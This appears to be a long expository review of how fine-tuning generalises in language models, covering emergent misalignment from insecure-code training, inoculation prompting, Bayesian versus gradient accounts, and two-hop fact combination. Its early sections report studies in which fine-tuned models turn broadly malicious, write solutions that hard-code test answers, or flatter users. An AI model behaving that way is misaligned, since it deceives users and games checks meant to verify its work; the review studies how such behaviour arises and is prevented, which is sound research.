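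In pretraining, the model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. It thereby acquires a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, updates the probabilities of these hypotheses. If a training example pairs the input x with the output y, hypotheses that predict y as the Assistant's reply to x gain weight, and hypotheses that predict something else lose it. Written as Bayes' rule, with h for a hypothesis about the Assistant,

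P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h).

Training still leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, so the prompt and chance affect which one appears. Marks and colleagues also claim that the Assistant's traits largely determine how the whole system behaves.

On this view, training on a response y to a prompt x should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. One illustration is a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds, which then claimed that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses the old names probably lived in the nineteenth century, when there were 38 states. This is inductive out-of-context reasoning in which the hidden value is a speaker. The view also covers Berglund and colleagues' chatbots, such as Pangolin. A document stating that Pangolin answers in German is evidence about Pangolin, much as an actual German reply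 would be.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character explains all of an AI assistant's behaviour. The Assistant need not be one coherent persona that stays the same in every context, and the model can fall out of character altogether or simulate the character badly. A model that gets a simple sum wrong may be like a novelist whose characters misstate the boiling point of water because the novelist doesn't know it. Marks and colleagues also allow that post-training may add new capabilities.

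### Insecure code and the security class

The best-known evidence for the account is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reproduces an example in which the program should accept web addresses only from mycompany.com. The assistant's code checks each address against a pattern with an unescaped dot, which matches any character, so it also accepts notmycompany.com, a domain an attacker could register.

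After this training, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and 6% of the time on a wider set. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports a rate of about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1.

Betley, Tan and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user explained that the code was for a class on computer security. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls this the control that defines the phenomenon. The replies alone can't explain the difference, because they contained the same vulnerabilities in both cases. But in the formula above, the probability of y depends on x as well as h. A helpful person would readily supply a vulnerability for a lesson but would hardly ever slip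 one into a customer's program.

### How a few examples add up

Suppose the author of the training examples is either malicious, with a prior probability of 1%, or well-meaning. Suppose also that a malicious author would write the flawed code 30% of the time and a well-meaning one 10% of the time, through carelessness. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by the likelihood ratio, which is 3.

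| Flawed examples | Odds that the author is malicious | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |

The log-odds start at −4.60 and each example adds 1.10, so five examples bring them to 0.90. The first example barely changes the probability, while the fifth raises it by 26 percentage points, although both are equally strong evidence.

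Now suppose the prompt asks for code with a vulnerability, and both authors comply 95% of the time. The code then shows only that the author is willing to follow instructions. The ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the probability of a malicious author remains 1% however many examples follow.

### Inoculation prompting

If this view is right, developers should be able to train on bad outputs without making a model bad in general, by asking for those outputs in the training prompts. Two groups independently tried this in 2025 and called it inoculation prompting. Their training prompts included an instruction that elicits the unwanted behaviour, and they removed this instruction for testing.

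Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested the technique on harmless traits. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. In one run, every training prompt included an instruction to always respond in Spanish. When tested with a request to be concise instead, the model answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, although the fine-tuning data contained none. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, the model answered in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. In each run, the model adopted the trait that the training instruction did not explain. Results varied with the test prompt, and with a plain "You are a helpful assistant" the rate of capitalised English in the first run was only 35%.

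They then studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1, using insecure code and two other datasets. Training with a single system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost completely prevented broad misalignment. On the insecure code, a prompt describing an assistant whose code often has subtle errors also worked. A similar prompt that only described an assistant that writes code did not, so changing the prompt between training and testing is not enough on its own.

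These models still wrote insecure code when tested without the prompt, possibly because the prompt only partly explained the training examples. Telling the model that the Assistant is evil may explain why the code is harmful, but not why every reply contains a security flaw. Training on these examples can therefore still raise the probability of a persona that habitually writes insecure code but is otherwise decent.

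In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen that an assistant called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on German answers, with either "You are Alice" or "You are a helpful assistant" as the system prompt. After training with the helpful-assistant prompt, Bob answered in German too. After training with Alice's name, Bob still answered in Spanish, presumably because the model already associated Alice with German, so training didn't need to change how it answered as anyone else. When they skipped the first stage, training under Alice's name made Bob speak German too, although in that version the model hadn't been taught that Bob speaks Spanish. A variant with capital letters gave a weaker effect, so invented associations of this kind don't always work.

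Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether the technique lets a model learn the useful part of flawed data. They trained Qwen 2 7B only on Python solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model still produced more correct solutions than before training. In three other experiments, they trained models on sycophantic maths help, toxic Reddit replies, and restaurant reviews with a misleading correlation.

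In the sycophancy experiment's training data, the user proposes a correct answer and the assistant praises the user, confirms the answer and works it out. Adding a note to the prompt that the user's answer is correct generally made the trained model less inclined to agree with wrong answers. Instructions to praise the user mostly didn't have this effect, but they did reduce the amount of praise. Each kind of instruction therefore reduced the behaviour it mentioned, as one would expect if training teaches the model whatever behaviour the prompt leaves unexplained. However, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective, and it is hard to see why this should change what the examples are evidence for.

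The researchers also measured how strongly each prompt elicited the unwanted behaviour before training. Prompts that elicited it more strongly tended to be better inoculations, with correlations of 0.57 for cheating in the Mixtral model, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for the misleading reviews. This matters for the belief-updating account because it shows that a measurement taken before training can predict how far a behaviour will spread.

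### Evidence or surprise

The same results have another explanation, which doesn't require hypotheses about authors. Training changes a model more when the model predicts the training outputs badly. A prompt that elicits the behaviour makes these outputs less surprising, so there is less left to learn. Tan and colleagues favour this explanation, and Wichers and colleagues express it in a simple model. If training goes on until the trait reaches the level found in the data, then

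change in trait without the prompt = k × (level in the data − level elicited by the prompt before training),

where k measures how well the change carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Take a trait that a model shows at level 10 by default and at level 80 when instructed, with training data at level 90. Inoculated training raises the default by 10k, whereas ordinary training raises it by 80. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini that covered eight traits and four combinations of data and prompt, k was consistently close to 1.

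The formula also predicts that training will reduce a trait if the prompt elicits more of it than the data contain, and this happened in one case. Bayesian reasoning leads to the same prediction. If someone is told to be brief and still writes replies of moderate length, that is evidence that they are wordy.

In principle, the two explanations make different predictions. Bayesian updating depends on how much an output's probability differs between personas, while surprise depends on how improbable the output is under the model as a whole. Answers in an invented cipher would be extremely surprising, but a malicious speaker would be hardly more likely to give them than a kind one. Updating over personas therefore predicts that training on these answers would leave the Assistant's character unchanged. Inoculation experiments can't distinguish the two explanations, because a prompt that makes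 an output nearly certain for every persona also makes it unsurprising.

Inoculation sometimes works even when the ratio should not be 1. Wichers and colleagues tried several prompts on Qwen 2, and none elicited any cheating before training, probably because this base model had not learned to follow instructions. A well-meaning author who ignores the prompt would not write the cheating code, so the code should still count as evidence against such an author. The model may have learned to follow instructions early in training, and the prompt would then begin to explain the remaining examples. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar problem in work on emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompts often fail to elicit either the bad advice or the broader misalignment from the original model, perhaps because it refuses harmful requests.

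Inoculation can also leave some misalignment behind. When Tan and colleagues added "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to the system prompt of the model trained on insecure code for a security class, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions a small fraction of the time. The original model did not do this with the same prompt. If the class had fully explained the flawed code, the model should not have learned any malice for the prompt to bring back. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), inoculation and other common remedies can leave misalignment intact on prompts that resemble the training data, a result that gives *Conditional misalignment* (2026) its title. So inoculation prompts may partly restrict the new persona to certain contexts instead of preventing it from forming.

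### Why most answers stay aligned

The worked example used five examples, but Betley, Tan and colleagues used 6,000. If each example triples the odds that the author is malicious, all 6,000 multiply them by 3⁶⁰⁰⁰, a number with 2,863 digits. Even if each example multiplied the odds by only 1.01, 1,000 examples would raise a prior of 1% to 99.5%. A strict Bayesian should therefore be almost certain that the author is malicious, yet only 20% of the model's answers to the selected questions were misaligned, and 6% of its answers to the wider set.

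The same arithmetic makes it puzzling that inoculation works. To keep the probability of malice below 2% after 6,000 examples, the prompt would have to bring the likelihood ratio below about 1.00012, and real prompts are surely not that exact. Wichers and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that inoculation may work less well with longer training, as we would expect if the ratio were slightly above 1, but it fails much more gradually than the arithmetic implies.

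One possible repair is that the examples are not independent. All of them come from one dataset with one format and a similar kind of flaw, so the second example tells the model less than the first. If the evidence is normally distributed and every pair of examples has correlation ρ, then n examples are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 6,000 examples are worth five, which would bring us back to 71%. This repair predicts that varied examples should change a model more than repetitive ones. Berglund and colleagues' chatbots fit this prediction, since paraphrases worked and identical copies did not. But nobody has measured ρ for insecure code, and choosing 0.2 because it gives a reasonable answer explains nothing.

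Another repair, which doesn't help by itself, is to suppose that the model contains a mixture of personas and draws one for each conversation. If a share π of conversations has a malicious author, and malicious authors are three times as likely as others to write each flawed example, the probability of such an example is proportional to 1 + 2π. This is highest when π is 1, so the evidence still favours a model that is always malicious.

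A mixture helps only if it includes other personas that predict the training data equally well. Suppose the prior is 98% for a well-meaning and competent Assistant, 0.4% for a malicious one, and 1.6% for one that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful. The training data soon rule out the first but fit the other two equally well, so the odds between those two stay at 1 to 4, and the malicious persona ends up with a probability of 20% whether there are 600 examples or 6,000. The difference between 20% and 6% would then mean that even a malicious character doesn't reveal itself on every question. I chose these priors to give the right answer, but this version still predicts that misalignment should level off as the dataset grows, and rise if new examples fit malice better than incompetence.

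The third repair is to discount the evidence, for instance by multiplying every log-likelihood ratio by a small constant. The belief-dynamics model that researchers have fitted to examples in prompts includes a form of discounting. To go from a prior of 1% to 20%, the constant would have to be about 1/2,000. It would have to be about 1/3,600 to give the 6% found on the wider set of questions. Both percentages come from the same fine-tuned models, and the same training data can't have two different discounts, so discounting can't be the whole explanation.

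If researchers can freely choose the correlation, personas and discount, the account could fit any rate of misalignment after the fact. It still makes testable predictions about the direction of a change and the ranking of datasets if the likelihoods are fixed in advance. Before training a model on the datasets, researchers could prompt it to play a malicious, a careless and an honest assistant, measure the probability that each gives to the training outputs, and use the ratios to predict which dataset will cause the most misalignment. The elicitation scores of Wichers and colleagues come closest to this, but they measure how often a prompt produces a behaviour, not how well different personas predict the data.

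One of Tan and colleagues' datasets would be a hard test of the belief-updating view. It contains unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but no harmful content. Training on it still caused some emergent misalignment, and telling the model during training that it was evil reduced this substantially. They suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in the answers. That may be right, since villains in fiction often have peculiar tastes. But the explanation is circular if the only evidence for the perceived malice is the misalignment it is supposed to explain. If malicious and honest personas gave these answers equal probability, the view would be wrong about this dataset.

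### In what sense gradient descent updates beliefs

Developers don't apply Bayes' rule when they fine-tune a model. They use gradient descent, and the two agree only under particular assumptions. Imagine a model that really is a mixture of two personas. With probability w it writes as a malicious author and otherwise as a well-meaning one, and a single adjustable parameter φ holds the log-odds of w. After a training example, let r be the probability of the malicious author that Bayes' rule would give. The gradient of the log probability of the example with respect to φ is exactly r − w, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

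φ → φ + η(r − w),

while Bayes' rule gives

φ → φ + log(likelihood ratio).

Both move in the same direction, and neither moves when the ratio is 1, because r then equals w. So in this idealised case, gradient descent matches the qualitative predictions about evidence and inoculation.

The sizes of the steps are different. With a likelihood ratio of 3, Bayes' rule always adds 1.10 to the log-odds. The gradient r − w is 0.019 when w is 1%, 0.25 when w is 50%, and 0.007 when w is 99%. With η = 1, gradient descent needs more than sixty examples to get from 1% to 71%, while Bayes' rule needs five. Gradient descent also counts an example again each time training repeats it, and the order of the examples can affect the result. A small learning rate and a limited number of steps will leave the model short of certainty, which is something like discounting the evidence, but the size of the discount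 depends on how probable the persona already is.

Real networks depart further from Bayes' rule because they have no separate parameter for the probability of each persona. The gradient acts on all trainable weights, so it can also change how each persona behaves. A model can fit the insecure code by making a malicious persona more probable or by making its well-meaning Assistant write worse code, and Bayes' rule over a fixed set of personas describes only the first. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* discusses a rival explanation in which broad misalignment is a by-product of optimisation, where changes that serve the narrow task happen to affect unrelated behaviour without any inference about an author. It also reports that the first gradient step on a Qwen model already pushes towards broad misalignment, and that the strength of the push depends on the intent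 expressed in the data. This fits an update about character, though a by-product could also depend on intent if malicious requests and replies share the same internal features.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models update coherently even when the evidence is in their context. In its task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, and reveals the preferred flight after each round. An ideal assistant would start with a probability for every possible set of preferences and update these probabilities with Bayes' rule.

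The researchers compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B. The version without task-specific training matched the ideal assistant's recommendations at close to the chance rate of one in three. A version fine-tuned on the user's true choices matched them 69% of the time, and one fine-tuned on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, matched them 84% of the time. The researchers also trained linear classifiers to read the model's estimate of the user's preferences from its activations. In both fine-tuned versions these estimates appeared in the middle layers, but they were closer to the ideal ones in the version trained on the ideal assistant. The version trained on true choices also used its estimates less effectively. When the researchers transferred internal beliefs into it from the version trained on the ideal assistant, its recommendations improved but still did not match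 that version's performance.

This concerns updating within a prompt after training, so it doesn't directly test whether fine-tuning itself works like an update. But it does mean that supporters of the belief-updating account can't take for granted that a pretrained model will weigh evidence correctly, or that ordinary training on correct answers will teach it to. Coherent updating improved most when the training targets reflected uncertainty.

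### Whether training only reweights personas

Post-training can teach an assistant things that no persona from pretraining knew. Marks and colleagues give the example of the special syntax that Anthropic's models use to call external tools. Changing the probabilities of existing personas can't add a new trait or skill, because Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. Marks and colleagues propose that the model instead learns a new fact about the Assistant, that it knows this syntax, and goes on simulating the Assistant as a character.

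This answer is reasonable, but it makes the account less precise. If training can add a skill to a persona, it can presumably also add a preference or a vice, and "selection" then describes the process only loosely. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact definition of a persona and that it is an open problem which kinds of learning their model rules out. They also find the strict view, that fine-tuning amounts to conditioning a predictive model on new evidence, somewhat too strong.

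Some observations by the view's own proponents count against its strict version. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it strongly dislikes. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The pretrained model behind it typically gave each about 50%. A model that had only learned what the Assistant is like would have no reason to expect a coin to favour the Assistant. One possible explanation is that the Assistant's traits also affect the text the model writes for other speakers. Personas would then still be central, but training would not be a clean update about one character.

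Marks and colleagues also cite mixed evidence on whether post-training gives models new capabilities. Models have struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities. However, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have acquired new ones. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training will create more opportunities for behaviour that doesn't come from any persona, although they had not found their persona-based account becoming less useful during 2025.

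Training may also damage the personas that it is supposed to choose between. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had models answer questionnaires while playing various characters, and compared models fine-tuned on harmful data with their originals and with models fine-tuned on benign data. The results suggest that harmful fine-tuning made the characters' answers more extreme and less nuanced. If training only changed the probabilities of the personas, the model should still play each one as well as before. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a looser alternative, in which fine-tuning reshapes a hidden variable that controls behaviour across many tasks. This allows the characters themselves to change, but because it does not assign probabilities to competing hypotheses, it does not predict how much any one example should count.

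## The view that models combine facts stored in their weights

The fact-linking account covers cases where a model has to combine a fact from fine-tuning with another fact stored in its weights. For example, after fine-tuning on the sentence "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. A persona can explain why training on insecure code makes a model malicious, but many conclusions, including this one, don't depend on who is speaking.

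The model could combine the two facts during training, so that it already associates the name "John Doe" with Japanese before it reads the question. Or it could combine them when it reads the question, by first recalling Tokyo and then using Tokyo to recall Japanese. There is evidence for both mechanisms, and they fail under different conditions.

### How training can supply a missing conclusion

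Huang and colleagues studied the case where the link forms during training. In their task, each fact about a person has an implication. For example, everyone who lives in Paris speaks French, and everyone who lives in Tokyo speaks Japanese. For some people, the training data contain both the fact and the implication, such as "Alice lives in Paris" and "Alice speaks French". For the rest, the data contain only the fact, such as "Raul lives in Paris". The researchers tested whether the model completes "Raul speaks" with "French", although no training example states the rule.

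Their model is a transformer with a single attention head and no MLP. The head's value matrix extracts information from earlier tokens, and its output matrix turns this into scores for the possible answers. If the head pays equal attention to the person s and the relation r, the score of answer a is

score(a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r), where W = W_O W_Vᵀ.

The relation's entry can make "speaks" favour languages over cities. The person's entry has to favour French over Japanese.

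Theorists often simplify such models by training W directly as one matrix, because both versions can express the same functions. Huang and colleagues trained both versions on data covering 80 people and 20 pairs of facts and implications. For one person in four, the training data included both the fact and the implication. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices generalised, reaching zero loss on the test questions.

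In the single matrix, W(French, Raul) is a separate parameter. Training on "Raul lives in Paris" raises W(Paris, Raul) but changes Raul's entries for all the languages by the same amount. Huang and colleagues prove that if these entries start equal, they stay equal, so the model can only guess among the 20 languages.

With separate matrices, each answer has a vector o and each person has a vector v, and W(a, s) is the product o·v. Training on Alice's two examples moves the vectors for Paris and French towards hers, so those two vectors become more alike. Training on Raul's example moves his vector towards the one for Paris, which also brings it closer to the one for French.

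### Why gradient descent prefers a small nuclear norm

The formal explanation uses the singular values of a matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. Two ways of measuring a matrix's size are

nuclear norm = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

Frobenius norm = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) = √(sum of the squared entries).

Once a model gets every training example right, gradient descent can still reduce the loss by making the weights larger. As training continues, the weights tend towards a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones by a given margin with the smallest possible parameters. For the single matrix, this means the smallest Frobenius norm of W. For separate matrices, it means the smallest value of

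½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Among all pairs of matrices whose product is W, the lowest value of this expression is exactly the nuclear norm of W. (For separate matrices, the theorem guarantees only a point that satisfies the conditions for an optimum, which need not be the best one.)

A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to see the difference. Suppose training has fixed three entries at 1, and x is the missing one:

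| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The squares of the two singular values add up to 3 + x², and the product of the singular values is the absolute value of the determinant, |x − 1|. The nuclear norm is therefore √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|), and the Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²).

| x | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 1.80 |
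| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest when x is 0, which leaves Raul with no language. The nuclear norm is smallest when x is 1, which makes Raul's column the same as Alice's. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so minimising it favours matrices with few independent directions, and copying Alice's column adds no new direction.

If a people have both entries and b people have only the fact, the same calculation gives the smallest nuclear norm at x = √(a/b), or at 1 if a is larger than b. With one person like Alice for every four like Raul, x is 0.5. This toy matrix leaves out the other cities and the relations, but Huang and colleagues prove that √(a/b), capped at 1, is also a lower bound on the margin in their full problem. The bound is positive even if only one person has both entries, which may be why models learn such associations from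 few examples. LoRA adapters are also products of two trained matrices, so a similar bias toward a small nuclear norm might help explain why the outputs of Wang and colleagues' rank-64 adapters lay almost along a single line.

This argument holds whether or not living in Paris causes people to speak French. The mathematics would be the same if, for example, everyone in Paris programmed in Java.

### Real and invented associations in five language models

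Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned five language models on invented people. One dataset paired cities with their real languages, another paired them with the wrong languages, and three others paired attributes with no causal connection. Each dataset had five facts and five implications. For a fifth of the people, the training data included both the fact and its implication. They tested the models on the implications for the rest.

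Each score is the average rank of the expected answer among all ten facts and implications, where a rank of 0 means the model gave that answer the highest probability.

| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, coding language | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
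| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a single mechanism produces both valid generalisation and hallucination, but the results for invented associations are uneven. If a model had learned only that the question asks for a colour, and guessed among the five colours, its average rank would be 2. OLMo's 1.84 for professions and colours is hardly better, and three of the scores are worse. The results for sport and music are much more convincing because all five models scored below 1.3.

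The perfect scores for real languages could also come from what the models knew before fine-tuning. They already knew that people in Paris speak French, so they could have answered without learning anything from the people who had both entries. The mathematics shows that one mechanism can produce both results in a one-layer model, but for the large models the table shows only that the same kind of training produces both.

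### Storing a fact, finding it and using it

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned OLMo 7B on facts about invented people, without including any implications of those facts, and then asked questions that also required a fact from pretraining. In one dataset, the new fact came first in the chain, as in "John Doe lives in Tokyo, and people in Tokyo speak Japanese". In the other, it came second, as in "the Sensoji temple is in Tokyo, and the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe". The entity that connects the two facts, here Tokyo, is called the bridge entity. The model generalised in both datasets.

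One proposal is that three groups of components work together. Informative components store the new fact as changes to their weights. Upstream components turn the question into an input that retrieves the fact, for instance by forming a representation of "John Doe". Downstream components process the retrieved information, for instance by mapping Tokyo to Japanese. Fine-tuning needs to make substantial changes only to the informative components, because the other two groups can already perform their functions.

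To find these groups, Feng and colleagues defined a score for each role. Let R be a measure of how well the model answers, such as the log probability of the right answer. The informative score of a component C is

I(C) = R(original model with C's fine-tuned weights) − R(original model).

For the downstream score, C keeps its original weights but receives the input it would get if all earlier layers had their fine-tuned weights. The score is how much its new output raises R. For the upstream score, they measured how much R falls when a constant replaces C's output, first with fine-tuned weights in the later layers and then with the original ones. An upstream component should matter more in the fine-tuned case, because there is a new fact to retrieve only in that case. They computed linear approximations to these scores because running every intervention separately would take a lot of compute.

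For the question about John Doe's language, the informative components were mainly early and middle MLPs at the tokens of his name, and the downstream components were in late layers at the last token. For the question about the mayor, the new fact came from late layers at the last token. We would expect this pattern if the model takes the two steps in order.

Feng and colleagues found more direct support for this by freezing some of the layers during fine-tuning, so that the new facts had to go into the others. With the first 24 layers frozen, the average rank of the right answer to the language questions worsened from 0 to 6.5, not far from the 9.25 of a model with no fine-tuning. With the last eight frozen instead, the average rank for the questions about mayors worsened from 1.8 to 6.6. In both cases, the models still recalled the facts themselves perfectly. A model can therefore store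 a fact in layers where it supports one kind of conclusion but not another. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to avoid this problem by storing the fact in many layers. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes two routes by which a model retrieves a fine-tuned fact, one through the tokens that name the entity and one through the final token before the answer. Sometimes either route is enough on its own, and sometimes the model needs both.

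### Why the order of the training data matters

Feng and colleagues suggest that downstream components form in pretraining when a model is trained on an implication of a fact already stored in its weights. The model can either memorise the new sentence or learn to derive it from the stored fact, and learning to derive it will help with other facts later. If the implication comes before the fact, the model has no stored fact to derive it from.

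To test this, they assigned animals to cities and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained copies of a model on 80 names, with the "dax" facts first, the "wug" implications first, or the two mixed. They then taught each copy "dax" facts about new names and tested it on the "wug" implications. All three copies had learned the original sentences, but the one trained on the implications first generalised far less to the new names. The researchers report the same experiment on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B.

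They also tried to move the learned rule from one model to another. They took the weight change from training a model on implications after it had learned the facts, and added it to a copy trained on different facts about the same names. The average rank of the implications of these different facts fell from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control that used the weight change from training on the implications alone, the average rank was 8.38. The weight change therefore contained something like a general conversion from cities to animals. It also contained some memorised answers, because the average rank of the original implications improved too, from 8.55 to 3.30.

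The explanation doesn't account for why even the model trained on the implications first generalised a little. Feng and colleagues attribute this to an unknown mechanism. It may be the process Huang and colleagues describe, since the vectors for Tokyo and the tiger could become similar whichever sentence came first.

### When both facts are new

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made the task harder by inventing both facts. They generated 693 chains such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 chains, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, to encourage the model to learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the model saw only the two separate facts, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer.

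All four models they tested, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the individual facts. The models answered the held-out questions well when they could write out the intermediate step, but performed at chance when they couldn't. The open models assigned the right city no higher probability than cities shuffled at random. Berglund and colleagues' chatbots had similar trouble with two-hop prompts.

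Storing the facts in the wrong order of layers can't fully explain why the model fails to combine them. If the birthplace is in layer 10 and the marriage in layer 20, the model identifies Hay too late to retrieve her birthplace. But random placement would put the facts in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also trained the marriages into the first 12 layers of Llama and the birthplaces into the next 12, and the model still failed. Adding a second training objective, which rewarded the model for representing Hay at an intermediate layer, didn't help either.

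Llama did answer some questions correctly when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also answered some when only one fact was new. The researchers taught it facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 such datasets, it recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the facts from pretraining about 65% of the time. It answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions, so it often failed to combine two facts that it could recall. Feng and colleagues' results look much better, partly because their measure gives credit for ranking the right answer near the top.

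Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem is how the model represents Hay. Training on the marriage teaches the model to produce a representation that makes "Hay" a likely output. Training on the birthplace teaches it to respond to "Hay" as input. Nothing in the training makes these two representations alike. When the model writes the name down, the name becomes input, which would explain why written reasoning solves the problem.

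The reversal curse may have a similar cause. Berglund and colleagues used this name in a separate paper for the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". For example, a model that has learned that Russ is married to Hay may be unable to name Hay's spouse. This makes sense if the weights store a one-way link from Russ to Hay, with nothing stored under Hay. It is harder to explain if training updates a coherent set of beliefs, because the sentence is equally good evidence about both people. Balesni and colleagues note that other researchers have found the reversal curse in models pretrained on natural text, so it isn't just a side effect of fine-tuning. Because of the reversal curse, training on both facts in one document could teach a direct link from Russ to Showing only if Showing comes after Russ.

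### Practice at the second step

Researchers who train small transformers from scratch can control exactly which combinations of facts a model has seen. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained GPT-2 models on invented facts and on two-hop questions built from most of those facts. They left the remaining facts out of the two-hop questions, so the models saw those facts only in isolation.

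The model learned in three stages. It first memorised its training data. Much later, it began to answer questions that combined facts in new ways, if those facts had appeared in other two-hop questions. Later still, it could use a fact that had appeared only on its own, but only as the first step of the chain. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) had already found that transformers learn to combine stored facts reliably only if training continues far beyond overfitting.

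The model could use a fact as the second step of a question only if training questions had used that fact in the same position. It failed with facts it had seen only in isolation, and even with facts that had served as the first step in many training questions. So it had not learned a general procedure for looking up whatever fact comes next.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trace this failure to how the model's layers divide the work of recalling a fact. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 facts, 5% of which were isolated, meaning they never appeared in a two-hop question. By layer 5, the model had a usable representation of the bridge entity. It still answered correctly when they replaced this representation with one of the same entity taken from a different fact. But when the model learns an isolated fact such as "Hay was born in Showing",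 its lower layers find Showing and its upper layers only have to pass it on. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduces almost everything the upper layers do with such a fact. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive Hay and have to find Showing themselves, which they never learned to do for this fact.

If this is right, letting the model use its lower layers twice should solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that a representation of Hay from the first pass could go through the layers that store Hay's birthplace. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% on questions where only the second fact was isolated, and reached 84% where both were. On questions in ordinary language built from a public database, accuracy was 79% and 66%, respectively. This also explains why Balesni and colleagues couldn't solve the problem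 by moving facts to later layers, since those layers had still learned the birthplaces from the word "Hay" and not from the result of an earlier lookup.

One result that doesn't fit is that OLMo could use John Doe's new job as mayor of Tokyo as a second step without being trained to use it that way, which the small transformers never managed. Tokyo may have served as a bridge entity so often in pretraining that OLMo represents the city similarly as input and output. Pretraining provides no such examples for an invented person like Hay. Testing the same new facts about familiar and unfamiliar bridge entities would show whether this explains the difference.

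### Longer chains and questions about the real world

Two-hop questions about real people and places are easier to find, but the scores are harder to interpret. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may get the answer right only because it has seen her name and "United States" together many times, or because it guesses a country that has hosted often. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

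Balesni and colleagues also compared several generations of models on real two-hop questions, after removing some of the shortcuts. Models did worse when they had to answer immediately, although the gap appeared to shrink in larger models. Larger models may be better at combining facts, or they may have memorised more of the answers. The tests with invented facts rule out memorisation, but they covered only four models, all released in 2024, and the test with one new fact used only Llama 3 8B. These tests therefore don't show whether later models have overcome the limitation.

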